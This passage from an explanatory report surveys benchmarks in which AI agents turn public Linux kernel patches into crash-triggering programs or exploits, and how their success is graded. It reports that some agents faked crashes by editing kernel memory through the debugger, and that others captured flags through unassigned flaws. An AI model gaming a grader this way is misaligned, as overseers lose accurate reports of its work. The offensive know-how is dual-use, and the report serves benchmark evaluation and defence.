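# Benchmarks of AI agents reproducing known Linux kernel vulnerabilities from public patches

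## What it means to reproduce a kernel flaw from its patch

Benchmarks of patch-based vulnerability reproduction measure whether an AI agent can use the public fix for a Linux kernel flaw to write a program that triggers the flaw on an unpatched kernel. These flaws are n-day vulnerabilities, meaning they are publicly known and have a fix, though many machines may still lack it. The fullest study, *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, 2026), describes a system called K-Repro and its results on 100 such flaws. The task matters because an attacker has to trigger a known flaw before turning it into an attack, and a defender who can trigger it learns which versions it affects and how urgently to fix them.

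### The kernel and its flaws

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It allocates memory and processor time, moves data to and from disks and networks, and controls which users may read which files. Instead of doing these things directly, ordinary programs make system calls, which are requests to the kernel to open a file or send data, for example. The kernel carries out each request or refuses it. *SoK*, a survey of 121 public kernel exploits by Hu, Ding and colleagues, cites figures that put Linux on all of the world's top 500 supercomputers and 96% of the top one million servers. Android is also based on Linux. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, puts the kernel's size at over 20 million lines of code, with thousands of contributors.

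Linux is a monolithic kernel, meaning that its file systems, network code and most of its device drivers share the same memory and run with the same unlimited rights. A single bug in a rarely used networking feature can therefore let an attacker rewrite the records of which user is the administrator and take over the whole machine. The attacker usually starts with limited access, such as an ordinary account on a shared server or an app on a phone. Going from there to full control of the machine (the "root" account, in Linux terms) is called local privilege escalation.

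Most of these flaws are mistakes in handling memory. Hu and colleagues attribute 70% of the kernel's recorded vulnerabilities to memory corruption.

- A use-after-free happens when the kernel releases a piece of memory and then goes on using it. Suppose a network connection closes and the kernel frees its record, but a timer still holds the record's address. When the timer fires, it writes into memory that may by now hold something else entirely.
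- An out-of-bounds access is a read or write past the end of an object. A table has eight slots, a program asks for slot nine, and the code does not check.
- A race condition is an error that appears only when two operations overlap in an unlucky order. One processor core checks that a record exists, and another core deletes it a moment before the use.

The labels overlap because a race often causes a use-after-free. Of the 82 flaws in Pu and colleagues' collection that involve use-after-free or double-free (releasing the same memory twice), 22 are also races.

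### What a patch contains

A kernel patch consists of a diff and a commit message. The diff lists the lines of code that the developer removed and added, with the names of the files and functions around them. The commit message is the developer's explanation, and some developers disclose more about the flaw than others. Pu and colleagues sorted the messages for their 100 flaws by hand. Thirteen did not mention that anyone could trigger a problem; such a message might present the change as a simplification of the code. Another 79 mentioned a problem but did not describe how to reproduce it, and only eight gave concrete steps for triggering it.

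Many commit messages also carry tags for maintainers of older kernel versions. A "Fixes" tag names the earlier commit that introduced the bug, and a "Cc: stable" tag asks maintainers to consider the change for the versions they still support. In *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable the "Fixes" tag is. They picked 50 bug-introducing commits that already had programs to trigger the bug, and ran those programs on Ubuntu kernels that contained the bug and lacked the fix. The programs worked for 45 of the 50, so the tag is a good guide to which kernels are vulnerable, for attackers as well as maintainers.

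Reproducing a kernel flaw from its patch means working out the sequence of system calls, with the right arguments and in the right state, by which an ordinary program makes the kernel reach the faulty line and misbehave there. The patch rarely contains this sequence.

### The patch gap

Linux developers fix bugs first in the mainline, the public development version of the kernel. Maintainers then copy the fix into the stable and long-term-support branches, which receive repairs but no new features. Distributions such as Ubuntu, Debian and Android take the fix from those branches into their own kernels, and users then have to install the update. Anyone can read the fix once it is in the mainline, and the patch gap is the time from then until it reaches the machines that need it.

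A case from May 2026 shows how quickly someone can turn a public patch into an exploit. The flaw, Dirty Frag, gives an ordinary user root access, and its discoverer had agreed with the distributions to keep the details secret until 12 May. The Hacker News' *DirtyDecrypt PoC Released for Linux Kernel CVE-2026-31635 LPE Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the fix entered a public code repository on 5 May. Two days later an outside researcher, SiCk, published an exploit. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) reports starting from the public commit alone, without knowing about the embargo or the discoverer's write-up. Some outside help was available, since another security researcher had already remarked publicly that the commit resembled an earlier root flaw, Copy Fail. SiCk called the work "standard practice once a security-relevant fix lands in a public tree". Benchmarks of patch-based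 reproduction give agents the first part of this job.

Two studies measured the gap. Li and colleagues followed patches into long-term branches and eight distributions. In *Aftershock* (2026), Shehada and Qian followed the fixes for 17 flaws that they had shown to be exploitable from an Android app.

| Where the fix has to arrive | Delay after it enters the mainline | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Newest long-term branches | about 5% of patches take over 100 days | Li and colleagues |
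| Older long-term branches | 15% to 25% take over 100 days | Li and colleagues |
| Arch, Fedora | almost all arrive within 100 days | Li and colleagues |
| Amazon Linux, Android's common kernel | about 20% take 100 days or more | Li and colleagues |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise | about 20% take over 300 days | Li and colleagues |
| Android's monthly kernel branches | median 21.5 days where the fix has arrived; at least 71.4 days counting branches still without it | Shehada and Qian |
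| Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones | median 181 days | Shehada and Qian |

The two sets of figures measure different things. Li and colleagues counted every patch that maintainers copied, though most bug fixes don't close a security hole, and their delays leave out patches that nobody copied. Shehada and Qian counted only flaws that lead to root, which is closer to what an attacker cares about, but their 181-day figure comes from just eight pairs of flaw and phone. Neither figure is a definitive measure of the patch gap, but both support the looser statement in Pu and colleagues that security fixes often take dozens of days to propagate, and occasionally more than half a year.

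Part of the delay comes from volume, because maintainers have to spot the patches that matter among the more than 200 commits the mainline takes in each day. Li and colleagues found that about 30% of the patches in long-term branches had arrived out of order, probably because someone passed over them at first, and half of those were more than 100 days late. Testing takes time too. On 3 November 2026, Ubuntu was still testing its fix for a critical use-after-free in the code for incoming network connections, weeks after Debian had shipped its own, although the change was reportedly two lines long. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, answered that it tests kernels on thousands of certified machines before release (Sneddon, 2026, *Ubuntu users slam Canonical over late Linux TCP bug fix*).

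### Five levels of achievement

"The agent reproduced the vulnerability" can mean several things, some far more useful to an attacker than others. Hu and colleagues divide kernel exploitation into three phases: from an internal error to corrupted memory, from corrupted memory to a primitive, and from the primitive to the attacker's goal. Adding a step before the error and another after the goal gives a scale of five levels.

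1. Reaching the faulty code. The program gets the kernel to execute the function that the patch changed. Nothing need go wrong there, since the function may run correctly millions of times a day.
2. Triggering the flaw. The kernel now makes the invalid memory access, and usually crashes. Researchers often switch on KASAN, a debugging feature that reports such accesses as they happen. Production kernels normally run without it, and there the same access may pass without any visible effect.
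3. Gaining a primitive. The attacker has turned the error into a limited but controlled power, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen kernel address.
4. Escalating privilege on a test machine. The program ends with root access on a system that the researchers prepared, where they know the exact kernel version and may have switched off some defences.
5. Doing so reliably on a deployed system. The exploit works most of the time, on hardware and software that people actually use, with the normal defences on.

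A level-2 result is already somewhat useful to an attacker, since a user who can crash a shared server can deny everyone else access to it. The crash does not give that user control over the machine.

Shehada and Qian's Android study is unusual in covering nearly the whole scale, and its agents succeeded less often at the higher levels. They tried to trigger 152 candidate flaws from an ordinary app on a virtual phone and succeeded with 38 (25%). From those 38, they built 17 exploits that gained root with production defences on (11% of the candidates). In repeated trials on freshly started virtual phones, the median exploit worked 90% of the time. The researchers also ran 14 trials of adapted exploits on physical Pixel phones, and 12 succeeded. The 25% and 11% rates depend on more than the agents' skill, because some of the 152 flaws may be impossible to reach from an app, and some that can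 be triggered may be impossible to exploit.

The term "proof of concept", or PoC, does not distinguish between these levels. In research on reproduction it often means only a program at level 2. Pu and colleagues, for example, count a kernel crash as success. Security news also uses the term for finished attacks. Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit* applies it to a short script that gives root on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE systems. A reader who knows the term from the news will easily mistake a benchmark's "PoC success rate" for success two levels higher.

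### Agents, and the state of the art before 2026

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads the patch and the surrounding source code, guesses what goes wrong, and writes a small program to test the guess. It compiles the program and runs it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can crash without harm, then reads the kernel's log and revises the program or the guess. It repeats this until it has a result, gives up or runs out of time. Unlike a chatbot asked for code, the agent gets feedback, so a wrong first attempt takes a few minutes and provides evidence for the next one.

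Before 2026, the leading method for this task was directed greybox fuzzing, which used no language model. A fuzzer runs software on enormous numbers of generated inputs and keeps the ones that cause crashes; for a kernel, the inputs are sequences of system calls. A directed greybox fuzzer also uses light instrumentation to measure how close each run came to a chosen place in the code, and it builds its next inputs from the ones that came closest. To reproduce an n-day flaw, researchers target the lines that the patch changed and run the fuzzer on the unpatched kernel. Pu and colleagues name SyzDirect, a directed fuzzer from 2023, as the best system of this kind for Linux.

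The kernel is hard to fuzz because each subsystem expects requests in its own complex format. Without a precise description of that format, a fuzzer produces mostly input that the kernel rejects at once. Researchers wrote these descriptions by hand or generated them automatically, but both methods left gaps and errors. Triggering most kernel bugs also requires several system calls in the right order, and many bugs depend on timing between threads that a fuzzer hits only by luck.

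Language models might help with the first of these problems because they can read the code that defines the requests, but early results on the kernel were poor. ReachabilityAgent, which prompted a model for inputs that would run chosen functions, attempted only level 1 and succeeded in one case out of five.

The most public trial was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran with its health counterpart ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) reports that 42 teams entered and seven reached the final, which ran for about 143 hours on 53 projects in C and Java. The 2024 semi-final included a Linux kernel task, which only one team solved, according to Pu and colleagues, who rely on a participant's blog post. The final had no kernel task; *ATLANTIS*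 (2025), a paper on one of the competing systems, describes the final's projects as derived from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. The competition also differed somewhat from reproducing a flaw from its patch, because teams worked from the commits that introduced the bugs.

From this record, Pu and colleagues got the impression that language models were not yet powerful enough to handle the kernel, and they set out to test it. The evidence was thin, with only five attempts at reaching functions and one competition task. The kernel's absence from the final doesn't measure ability, because the organisers set no kernel task there for teams to attempt.

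## How a patch-to-crash benchmark is built

In K-Repro, a script takes a patch and starts a kernel that still has the flaw the patch fixes. An agent then tries to crash that kernel.

### From commit identifier to verdict

For each case, a researcher only has to supply a commit identifier, a string of letters and digits that identifies one change in the Linux source repository. Pu and colleagues discuss, for example, commit 317eb968, which fixes a flaw in netfilter, the part of the kernel that filters network traffic.

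The script first extracts the patch. It then checks out the commit just before the fix and compiles that source code into a bootable kernel. This stage uses no language model, so every run on the same case gets the same kernel. The kernel runs in a virtual machine that starts from a saved snapshot, so its memory starts in the same state each time.

Next, the agent tries to trigger the flaw. On 317eb968, it wrote a C program to send a request to netfilter, but it got the format wrong and the request never reached the right part of the kernel. It then switched to nft, a standard command-line tool for setting up netfilter rules. Because nft formats requests correctly, the agent could trigger the flaw without fixing its own code.

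When a run ends, K-Repro saves the program, the agent's written report on the flaw, and a full log of the agent's tool calls and the virtual machine's output. A second script checks that the program and the report exist and searches the log for a kernel crash, which counts as success. Researchers can also use the log to see how the agent caused the crash.

### Where the cases come from

All 100 flaws come from kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for working Linux kernel exploits. It grew out of an earlier programme for Google Kubernetes Engine, a cloud service for running software. The earlier programme had paid researchers $1.8 million by June 2023, when Google renamed the kernel part kernelCTF (Google, 2023).

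"CTF" stands for capture the flag, a type of hacking contest. Google runs machines with target kernels and keeps a secret text, the flag, where an ordinary user cannot read it. A researcher shows that an exploit works by submitting the flag. Google accepts flaws that already have a public fix as well as new ones, and asks for the commit that fixed the flaw. It recommends publishing the exploit 30 days after the flaw becomes public, and pays only after the exploit is published.

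These entries suit a benchmark well because each comes with the patch to give the agent, proof that the flaw is real, and often a human solution to compare with the agent's. Pu and colleagues could not get such proof from the general catalogue of Linux vulnerabilities, because it includes potential bugs that nobody has shown can be triggered.

The benchmark started from all 116 entries released before 24 November 2025. It excluded entries whose fix was missing from the mainline repository and those whose vulnerable kernel would not boot in the benchmark's virtual machine, which left 100. The paper does not report how many of the 16 were excluded for each reason.

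### What the choice of cases does to the results

Someone has already exploited every flaw in K-Repro's set, which makes a failure easier to interpret than in Shehada and Qian's Android study, which had no such guarantee. But the set contains no flaws that people tried and failed to exploit, and no fixes for bugs that turned out to be harmless. An attacker who watches the mainline has to guess which commits are worth the effort, while K-Repro's agent is given only commits that someone has already chosen correctly. Its success rate is therefore probably higher than it would be if the same agent tried to get a crash from an arbitrary kernel bug fix.

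Networking code accounts for 84 of the set's 100 cases, based on Pu and colleagues' counts, with 34 in netfilter and 50 elsewhere in the network code. Another seven are in BPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. The remaining nine are in other parts of the kernel, from file systems to device drivers.

Part of this imbalance comes from Google's rules. The target kernels follow the configuration of Google's own cloud operating system, so a flaw in a phone's graphics driver cannot earn a reward. The mix also changes when Google enables or disables kernel features. In the year before June 2023, 60% of submissions exploited io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data. Google then restricted io_uring in its own products and, under an early version of the kernelCTF rules, disabled it in one of the target kernels. At most nine cases in the K-Repro set can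 be io_uring flaws, because the rest are in networking or BPF.

It is hard to tell whether this concentration makes the benchmark easier. Attackers have heavily targeted the subsystems in the set, and Pu and colleagues suspect that the resulting public documentation helps the model. But kernelCTF flaws are difficult in a way that many benchmark cases are not, which has to do with how people found them.

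Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, assembled 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, all of them user-space programs, which run outside the kernel. Nearly all benchmarks of this kind need flaws that someone can demonstrate. CyberGym's come from Google's OSS-Fuzz, so a fuzzer has already triggered each one. Google also runs a fuzzing service for the kernel, syzbot, but only three of the 100 kernelCTF cases overlap with flaws that syzbot can discover. Many of the others involve complicated races, which fuzzers reproduce poorly. Pu and colleagues count 24 race conditions among the 100 cases.

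AI agents can also help determine which tasks a benchmark includes. For *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had agents build each vulnerable program, get a PoC working with the help of the public bug report, and prepare a fix. Of 898 candidates, 200 passed this process. The benchmark therefore contains only flaws that an agent had already reproduced, though with more information than the tested agents receive. The K-Repro set has no such filter, since human researchers had to exploit its flaws but no agent had to reproduce them first.

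Pu and colleagues also built a second, more varied set to compare with SyzDirect, the directed fuzzer. They started with the 100 syzbot flaws from SyzDirect's own evaluation and rebuilt and booted the kernels for 85. The set includes flaws in file systems, memory management, storage and wireless networking. A fuzzer found all of them, so the set has the bias that the kernelCTF set avoids.

### The agent's tools

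K-Repro's tools fall into four groups. The counts in this table are averages per case for the stronger of the two model settings.

| Tool group | What the agent can do with it | Calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| Code browsing | Find where the source code defines or uses a name, and read chosen lines | 40.5 |
| Machine management | Start or restart the virtual machine; compile a C program and copy it in | 9.2 |
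| Machine interaction | Type commands at the console, interrupt a program, read its output and the kernel's messages | 55.5 |
| Debugger | Pause the kernel at a chosen point and inspect its memory | 24.4 |

The agent needs code-browsing tools because the kernel's source code is many times larger than a language model's context window, which is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once. The agent uses the tools to look up a function, see what that function calls, and read on from there.

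The agent gets feedback through the machine tools. If a program hangs the kernel, the agent restarts from the snapshot and tries another version. Kernel messages arrive in the same stream as the output of ordinary commands, so the agent doesn't need to check a separate log for signs of a crash. The agent tried an average of 7.4 versions of its program per case.

The debugger is GDB, a standard tool for inspecting running software. An agent can set a breakpoint at a line of code it suspects, run its program, and see whether the kernel stops there. A kernel stopped at a breakpoint looks from the console much like a frozen one, so K-Repro blocks the interaction tools until the agent lets the kernel continue. GDB can also change the kernel's memory, which gives the agent a way to fake a crash.

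The agent can also run shell commands outside the virtual machine, using a tool that is not in the table. This tool comes from Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line program for coding agents, which K-Repro runs on. Pu and colleagues left these commands out of their counts because they saw no significant effect on the results. They also turned off Codex's own sandbox and relied on a container, an isolated software environment, to keep the agent from doing damage.

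### Instructions and limits

Under the prompt, the agent must produce a working PoC and a report. The prompt includes instructions to read the code before running anything, form a hypothesis, revise or drop it if the evidence contradicts it, and keep going until the flaw triggers. It also includes practical advice about the tools, such as setting short timeouts and not searching the kernel's entire memory.

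The prompt also forbids the agent from looking for PoCs on the internet. K-Repro has its own control on internet access, and Pu and colleagues added the written rule so that the agent would not waste time trying. Such a ban is essential for kernelCTF cases because researchers have to publish their exploits to get paid, so an agent with a search engine could download an answer. But the ban cannot remove what a model learned in training. Both models have a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024, and developers submitted 58 of the 100 fixes before then.

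Each K-Repro run could last up to ten hours, with no limit on cost. The time limit caused none of the first-round failures, since the longest run in that round took just under five hours. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a working trigger and only two hours to develop it into a full exploit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 24%. Some of those runs might have succeeded with a longer limit.

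Pu and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, both designed for programming:

- GPT-5.1 Codex Max at the "XHigh" reasoning level was their main setting. The reasoning level controls how much intermediate work a model does before it answers or acts.
- GPT-5.1 Codex at the "Medium" level served as a comparison.

The paper calls these settings XHigh and Medium, which can mislead because they differ in model as well as reasoning level. If XHigh does better, the reason may be the extra reasoning, the better model, or both. OpenAI soon released newer models, including GPT-5.5, which appeared in ExploitGym in May 2026, so the results describe what agents could do around the end of 2025.

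### How the test kernel differs from one in use

A kernel's build options determine which features it contains. Pu and colleagues used syzbot's configuration for every case. It supports a broad range of subsystems, which helps when one configuration has to serve 100 different flaws. A company running web servers might leave out many of those features, in which case flaws in them wouldn't threaten it.

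The syzbot configuration also switches on KASAN, which keeps a map of the bytes the kernel may currently use. The compiler inserts a check of that map before memory accesses. If a program makes the kernel access memory it has already freed, KASAN reports the error immediately. Without KASAN, the kernel might carry on, or crash much later in an unrelated place. The agent therefore needs to cause only one bad access, whereas an attacker would also need to control what the access does. The checks also slow the kernel down, which changes the timing of races and could make a particular race easier or harder to hit.

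KASAN is one of several tools called sanitizers, and whether a benchmark uses them depends on what it measures. CyberGym keeps them on to detect the flaw reliably. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues rebuilt their user-space programs without sanitizers, because a sanitizer stops the program at the first memory violation and an exploit has to continue past that point.

K-Repro runs the mainline kernel as it was just before the fix, while servers and phones mostly run older branches with the distributor's own changes. A PoC that works on the mainline snapshot may need changes to work on those kernels.

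These differences sometimes put the agent at a disadvantage. Pu and colleagues examined 13 cases that have a human write-up but that the agent never reproduced in any of their experiments. Three failed because of the environment, for instance because the kernel configuration differed from the one the flaw needed. Every case was proven exploitable on Google's target kernels, but may not be exploitable on the rebuilt ones. For CyberGym, Wang and colleagues ran a known working input for each flaw to confirm that the rebuilt program still had the flaw. Pu and colleagues required only that the kernel boot, so a few of their 100 cases may have been impossible from the start.

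### What rights the PoC had

Pu and colleagues don't state whether the PoC ran as an ordinary user or as root on the test machine, which readers need to know to judge what K-Repro's crashes mean for security. They write that all experiments ran "purely from user space" and loaded no additional kernel modules, but user space covers every program outside the kernel, including those that root runs.

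A researcher starting without root access exploited each flaw on one of Google's targets, so the flaws can be exploited without starting as root. But the agents may have triggered them differently, and with root access they could have taken a shortcut that an ordinary user doesn't have. The agents' frequent use of nft doesn't show whether they needed root access. Changing network rules normally takes administrator rights, but Linux can give an ordinary user such rights inside a user namespace, a private compartment, if the system allows it.

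A crash that only root can cause gives an attacker almost nothing, because root can already shut the machine down. ExploitGym's kernel tasks make the limits on the attacker's privileges more explicit. They run the agent's program in a sandbox with restricted rights, and the agent has to retrieve a flag that even root inside a user namespace cannot read.

### How much the agent is told

In CyberGym, as in K-Repro, the agent must produce a program input that triggers a known flaw, but in CyberGym's main task it doesn't see the patch. It gets the unpatched source code and a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write these descriptions by rephrasing the commit message of the fix, then checked the wording by hand. They removed cases whose commit message gave too little information about the location or cause of the flaw. K-Repro keeps such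 cases, but its agent always sees the changed lines, which show where to start looking.

CyberGym has four levels, which differ only in the information they give the agent. Level 0 provides only the source code, so the agent has to find a flaw itself. Level 1 is the main task. Level 2 adds a crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when a known input crashed the program, with file names and line numbers. Level 3 adds the patch and the fixed source code. The table compares these levels with the other designs.

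| Design | Text about the flaw | Crash report | Patch | Working trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, level 0 | no | no | no | no |
| CyberGym, level 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| CyberGym, level 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| CyberGym, level 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SEC-bench | yes | yes | no | no |
| K-Repro | commit message | no | yes | no |
| ExploitGym, default setting | yes | available by running the trigger | no | yes |

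K-Repro doesn't match any of CyberGym's levels. The agent gets more information than at level 1, because it has the patch, but less than at level 3, because it doesn't get a crash trace from a working PoC.

Researchers disagree about which level is the most realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 on the grounds that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. The objection is fair if the benchmark is meant to imitate a developer who has just received a bug report, since no fix exists yet. But an attacker working on an n-day flaw starts from the public fix, so K-Repro's input is more realistic for that case, and a crash trace would leak part of the solution.

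The targets differ even more than the inputs. A typical CyberGym project has about 390,000 lines of code, a small fraction of the kernel's size. The agent's answer in CyberGym is one piece of input data, such as a malformed image file, and the known working inputs have a median size of 259 bytes. A kernel PoC is a program that must get a sequence of system calls right. An agent's score on one of these benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other.

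## How success is checked, and what the checks miss

A grader is the procedure that decides whether a run succeeded, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false success is a pass for a program that never triggered the assigned flaw, and a false failure is a fail for a program that did. K-Repro's grader looks for any kernel crash. CyberGym's runs the agent's answer on two builds of the software, one with the fix and one without, and looks for a crash only where the fix is missing. ExploitGym's hides a secret that only a working exploit can read, and a second agent then checks which flaw the exploit used. Applied to the same kernel program, these designs can give different verdicts:

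| What the program does | Any crash | Two builds | Secret and second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes the kernel through the assigned flaw | pass | pass | fail |
| Crashes the kernel through another flaw | pass | usually fail | fail |
| Triggers the assigned flaw with administrator rights that an attacker would lack | pass | pass | fail |
| Gains root through the assigned flaw with no crash or KASAN report | fail | fail | pass |

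ExploitGym fails the plain crash in the top row because it tests for a full exploit, two levels above a trigger.

### Any crash counts

K-Repro's script accepts any kernel crash and does not check where it occurred. Pu and colleagues followed this common practice because one kernel flaw can cause many different crashes. A use-after-free may produce a KASAN report in one run and a bad pointer in seemingly unrelated code in the next, depending on what has reused the freed memory. A script that required one particular crash message would reject many genuine triggers, and software cannot easily tell whether two different crashes have the same cause.

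They also argue that a kernel crash in their setup shows that the agent triggered a kernel vulnerability, because everything ran from user space. This holds only if the program lacks administrator rights, since Linux has a documented way for administrators to crash the kernel on purpose to test crash reporting. Even without those rights, the agent may have triggered a vulnerability other than the assigned one, because the test kernels date from the time of each fix and contain other bugs that an agent can trigger by accident.

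To guard against this, Pu and colleagues read the kernel logs and tool calls from the successful XHigh runs by hand to check that each crash happened at the right point. They don't report how many crashes, if any, happened at the wrong point. They also don't describe a similar review of the Medium runs, so XHigh's first-round result is the best-checked figure in the paper.

Pu and colleagues also found four cases in which an agent had used the debugger to change the kernel's memory or call kernel functions directly, so its program had not caused the crash. They classed these as cheating, counted them as failures, and added rules to the script to catch the same behaviour in other runs. They don't report which model was responsible. Each model had 100 cases, so if all four came from the same model, counting them as successes would have raised its score by four percentage points.

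The shortcut is not very surprising, because the agents were told to keep going until the flaw triggered and had a tool that could crash the kernel without using the flaw. A rule written to catch one shortcut may miss others. Rerunning the finished program by itself is a more general defence. K-Repro's script instead reads the log of the agent's own session, where the crash could have come from an earlier version of the program or a command typed at the console.

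*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check that Anthropic used for Windows kernel flaws. The grader recompiles the agent's source code and runs the result as an ordinary user on a virtual machine the agent never touched, so a crash made with a debugger would not happen again. A language model then reruns the program and looks for tampering with the grader, crashes caused by other flaws, and attacks that would be unrealistic outside the test.

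Rerunning a program can miss a successful reproduction when the flaw is a race condition. A program that wins the race once in five attempts may crash the kernel during the agent's session and then fail when the grader reruns it. K-Repro's any-crash rule is lenient here because a single crash is enough.

### A crash on one build only

CyberGym's grader runs the agent's input on the version of the program just before the fix, and then on the fixed version. If a sanitizer reports a violation only in the earlier version, the agent has reproduced the flaw. The reasoning is that the two builds differ only by the patch, so a crash that disappears must have depended on something the patch changed.

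Wang and colleagues also count a crash of CyberGym's fixed build as a different kind of success, meaning that the agent found another bug or that the fix was incomplete. They report the two rates separately, which gives some idea of how often a grader that accepts any crash would be wrong. In the original evaluation, an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the target flaw in 11.9% of cases and crashed the fixed build in 2.2%. The inputs that crashed the fixed build probably crashed the unfixed one too. If so, and if the two groups don't overlap, about one in six successes under an any-crash rule (2.2 of 14.1) would have failed the stricter test. Newer models score much higher, and the kernel may behave differently, so this is only a rough guide to K-Repro.

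The test works better when the two builds are more similar. Xiao and colleagues used it for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but they compared whole releases: the last one without the fix and the first one with it. Fifteen of their 18 flaws were fixed in the same release, Firefox 148. A program written for one of the 15 could therefore trigger another, crash only the old build, and pass. Xiao and colleagues used an agent and manual inspection to remove duplicates among the finished exploits, but they mention no such step for the crashes. CyberGym has less of this problem because its builds are one commit apart, and Wang and colleagues dropped cases whose commit message described several fixes.

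A test that requires a trigger to crash the vulnerable build but not the fixed one can give the wrong result even when the builds differ by a single commit. Some patches disable a whole feature or code path instead of repairing the faulty line. This also stops crashes from any other bug that a program can reach only through that path, so an agent can trigger one of those bugs and pass without reproducing the assigned one. If a patch is incomplete, a correct trigger may still crash the fixed build and fail the test.

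Race conditions are even harder to check. Suppose the grader runs each program once on the unfixed build and once on the fixed one. A program that triggers an unrelated race in 30% of its runs has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of crashing only the unfixed build and passing. A program that triggers the assigned race at the same rate has a 70% chance of failing, because it gets only one run in which to crash the unfixed build.

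If a program causes a crash in 30% of runs, running it ten times on each build cuts the chance of seeing no crash to under 3% (0.7¹⁰), and both kinds of error become rare. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) runs each PoC ten times for this reason when checking whether a patch works. Ten runs are still too few for a very narrow race, because a program that succeeds 2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all ten.

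K-Repro could have screened the runs that nobody reviewed by hand by also testing the fixed kernel. It already compiles the kernel from the commit before the fix, so this would have taken only one more compilation per case. Because 24 of the 100 cases are races, a single run per build would not have been enough.

### Capturing a secret

Each ExploitGym environment generates a random string as its flag. An agent that submits the right string has almost certainly run code with privileges it should not have had. The flag is much harder to fake than a crash in a log, and an agent can't copy it from a published write-up because it is new.

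Xiao and colleagues use a similar idea for Windows. Their grader checks which user is logged in before and after the exploit runs, to see whether it changed from an ordinary account to SYSTEM, the Windows equivalent of root. Each check includes a random value so that the agent's program can't just print the expected answer.

The flag proves that the agent gained control of the target, but not how. ExploitGym therefore has a second AI agent, the judge, read the full record of the attempt, the exploit files and the description of the assigned flaw, then decide whether the exploit used that flaw. Wang and colleagues tested two judges against human labels. Two of the researchers independently examined 59 successful runs and set aside one that both found unclear. Of the remaining 58 runs, 30 had used the assigned flaw and 28 had not. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the humans on all 58. The Claude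 Opus 4.6 judge agreed on 56 and wrongly passed two exploits of unrelated bugs.

These results are good, but the sample is small. Even with 58 correct answers out of 58, the true error rate could be as high as about 5% (calculated here, at 95% confidence). In the main evaluation, the two judges agreed on 294 of 313 runs, and people decided the other 19.

The runs of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 are an exception, because only the Claude-based judge, the more lenient one, graded them. Mythos Preview is one of the two strongest models in the benchmark, but the effect on its results is probably small. The judge wrongly passed two of the 28 off-target exploits in the test, and at the same rate about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong (arithmetic).

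The human labels show only whether the exploit reached and triggered the intended vulnerable code. An exploit could do that and still succeed for another reason. Running it on the patched build would test more directly whether its success depends on the vulnerability. Xiao and colleagues did this for their Firefox exploits, which had to read a secret on the vulnerable build and fail to read it on the patched one.

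The flag also produces false failures if the aim is to measure progress towards an attack. An agent that can read and write any kernel memory, but runs out of time before reaching the flag, gets the same score as one that did nothing. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of the benchmark.

### Success through the wrong flaw

Agents often succeed through a flaw other than the assigned one. Across ExploitGym's user-space, browser and kernel tasks, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of those runs (43%) did not count because the exploit had not used the assigned flaw. The figure was 69 of 226 (31%) for Mythos Preview and 11 of 65 (17%) for GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues don't break these figures down by type of software, so the share for the kernel alone could be quite different.

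They read some of the records to find out what had happened. Usually, the agent found a more useful bug near the assigned one while studying the code, and switched to it. In rarer cases, it decided that the assigned bug could not be exploited and looked for another by reading more source code or, in a few runs, by fuzzing.

OpenAI had the same problem when its agents were tasked with finding and exploiting unknown flaws in the latest Linux kernel. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, the agents in an early run claimed 200 successful root exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of these reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. An automatic test for root access would have passed all 20. OpenAI then tightened the task's rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

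The 10% in OpenAI's run is well below the 31% and 43% for the two strongest models in ExploitGym, but the settings differ too much for a direct comparison. ExploitGym uses old software versions containing flaws that have since been published, so a model may know about them. Some of the flaws it assigns may also be impossible to exploit, which pushes the agent towards other flaws. OpenAI's agents worked on a current kernel and received bugs that other agents had already reproduced.

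It is unclear whether K-Repro's agent is more or less likely to stray from the target vulnerability than an agent that must gain root access. It has less reason to stray, because the patch shows where to look and it needs only a crash. But it is also much easier to cause a crash by accident than to gain root access that way.

Whether wrong-flaw successes should count depends on the question being asked. An attacker who wants root on an old server doesn't care which flaw provides it, so the number of captured flags is arguably the better measure of that threat. Wang and colleagues call the alternative exploits an important sign of capability. But a defender assessing how dangerous one flaw is would draw the wrong conclusion from an exploit of another. In a benchmark of patch-based reproduction, a wrong-flaw success is an error because the agent didn't turn the given patch into a trigger for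 the flaw it fixes.

### Flaws that never crash

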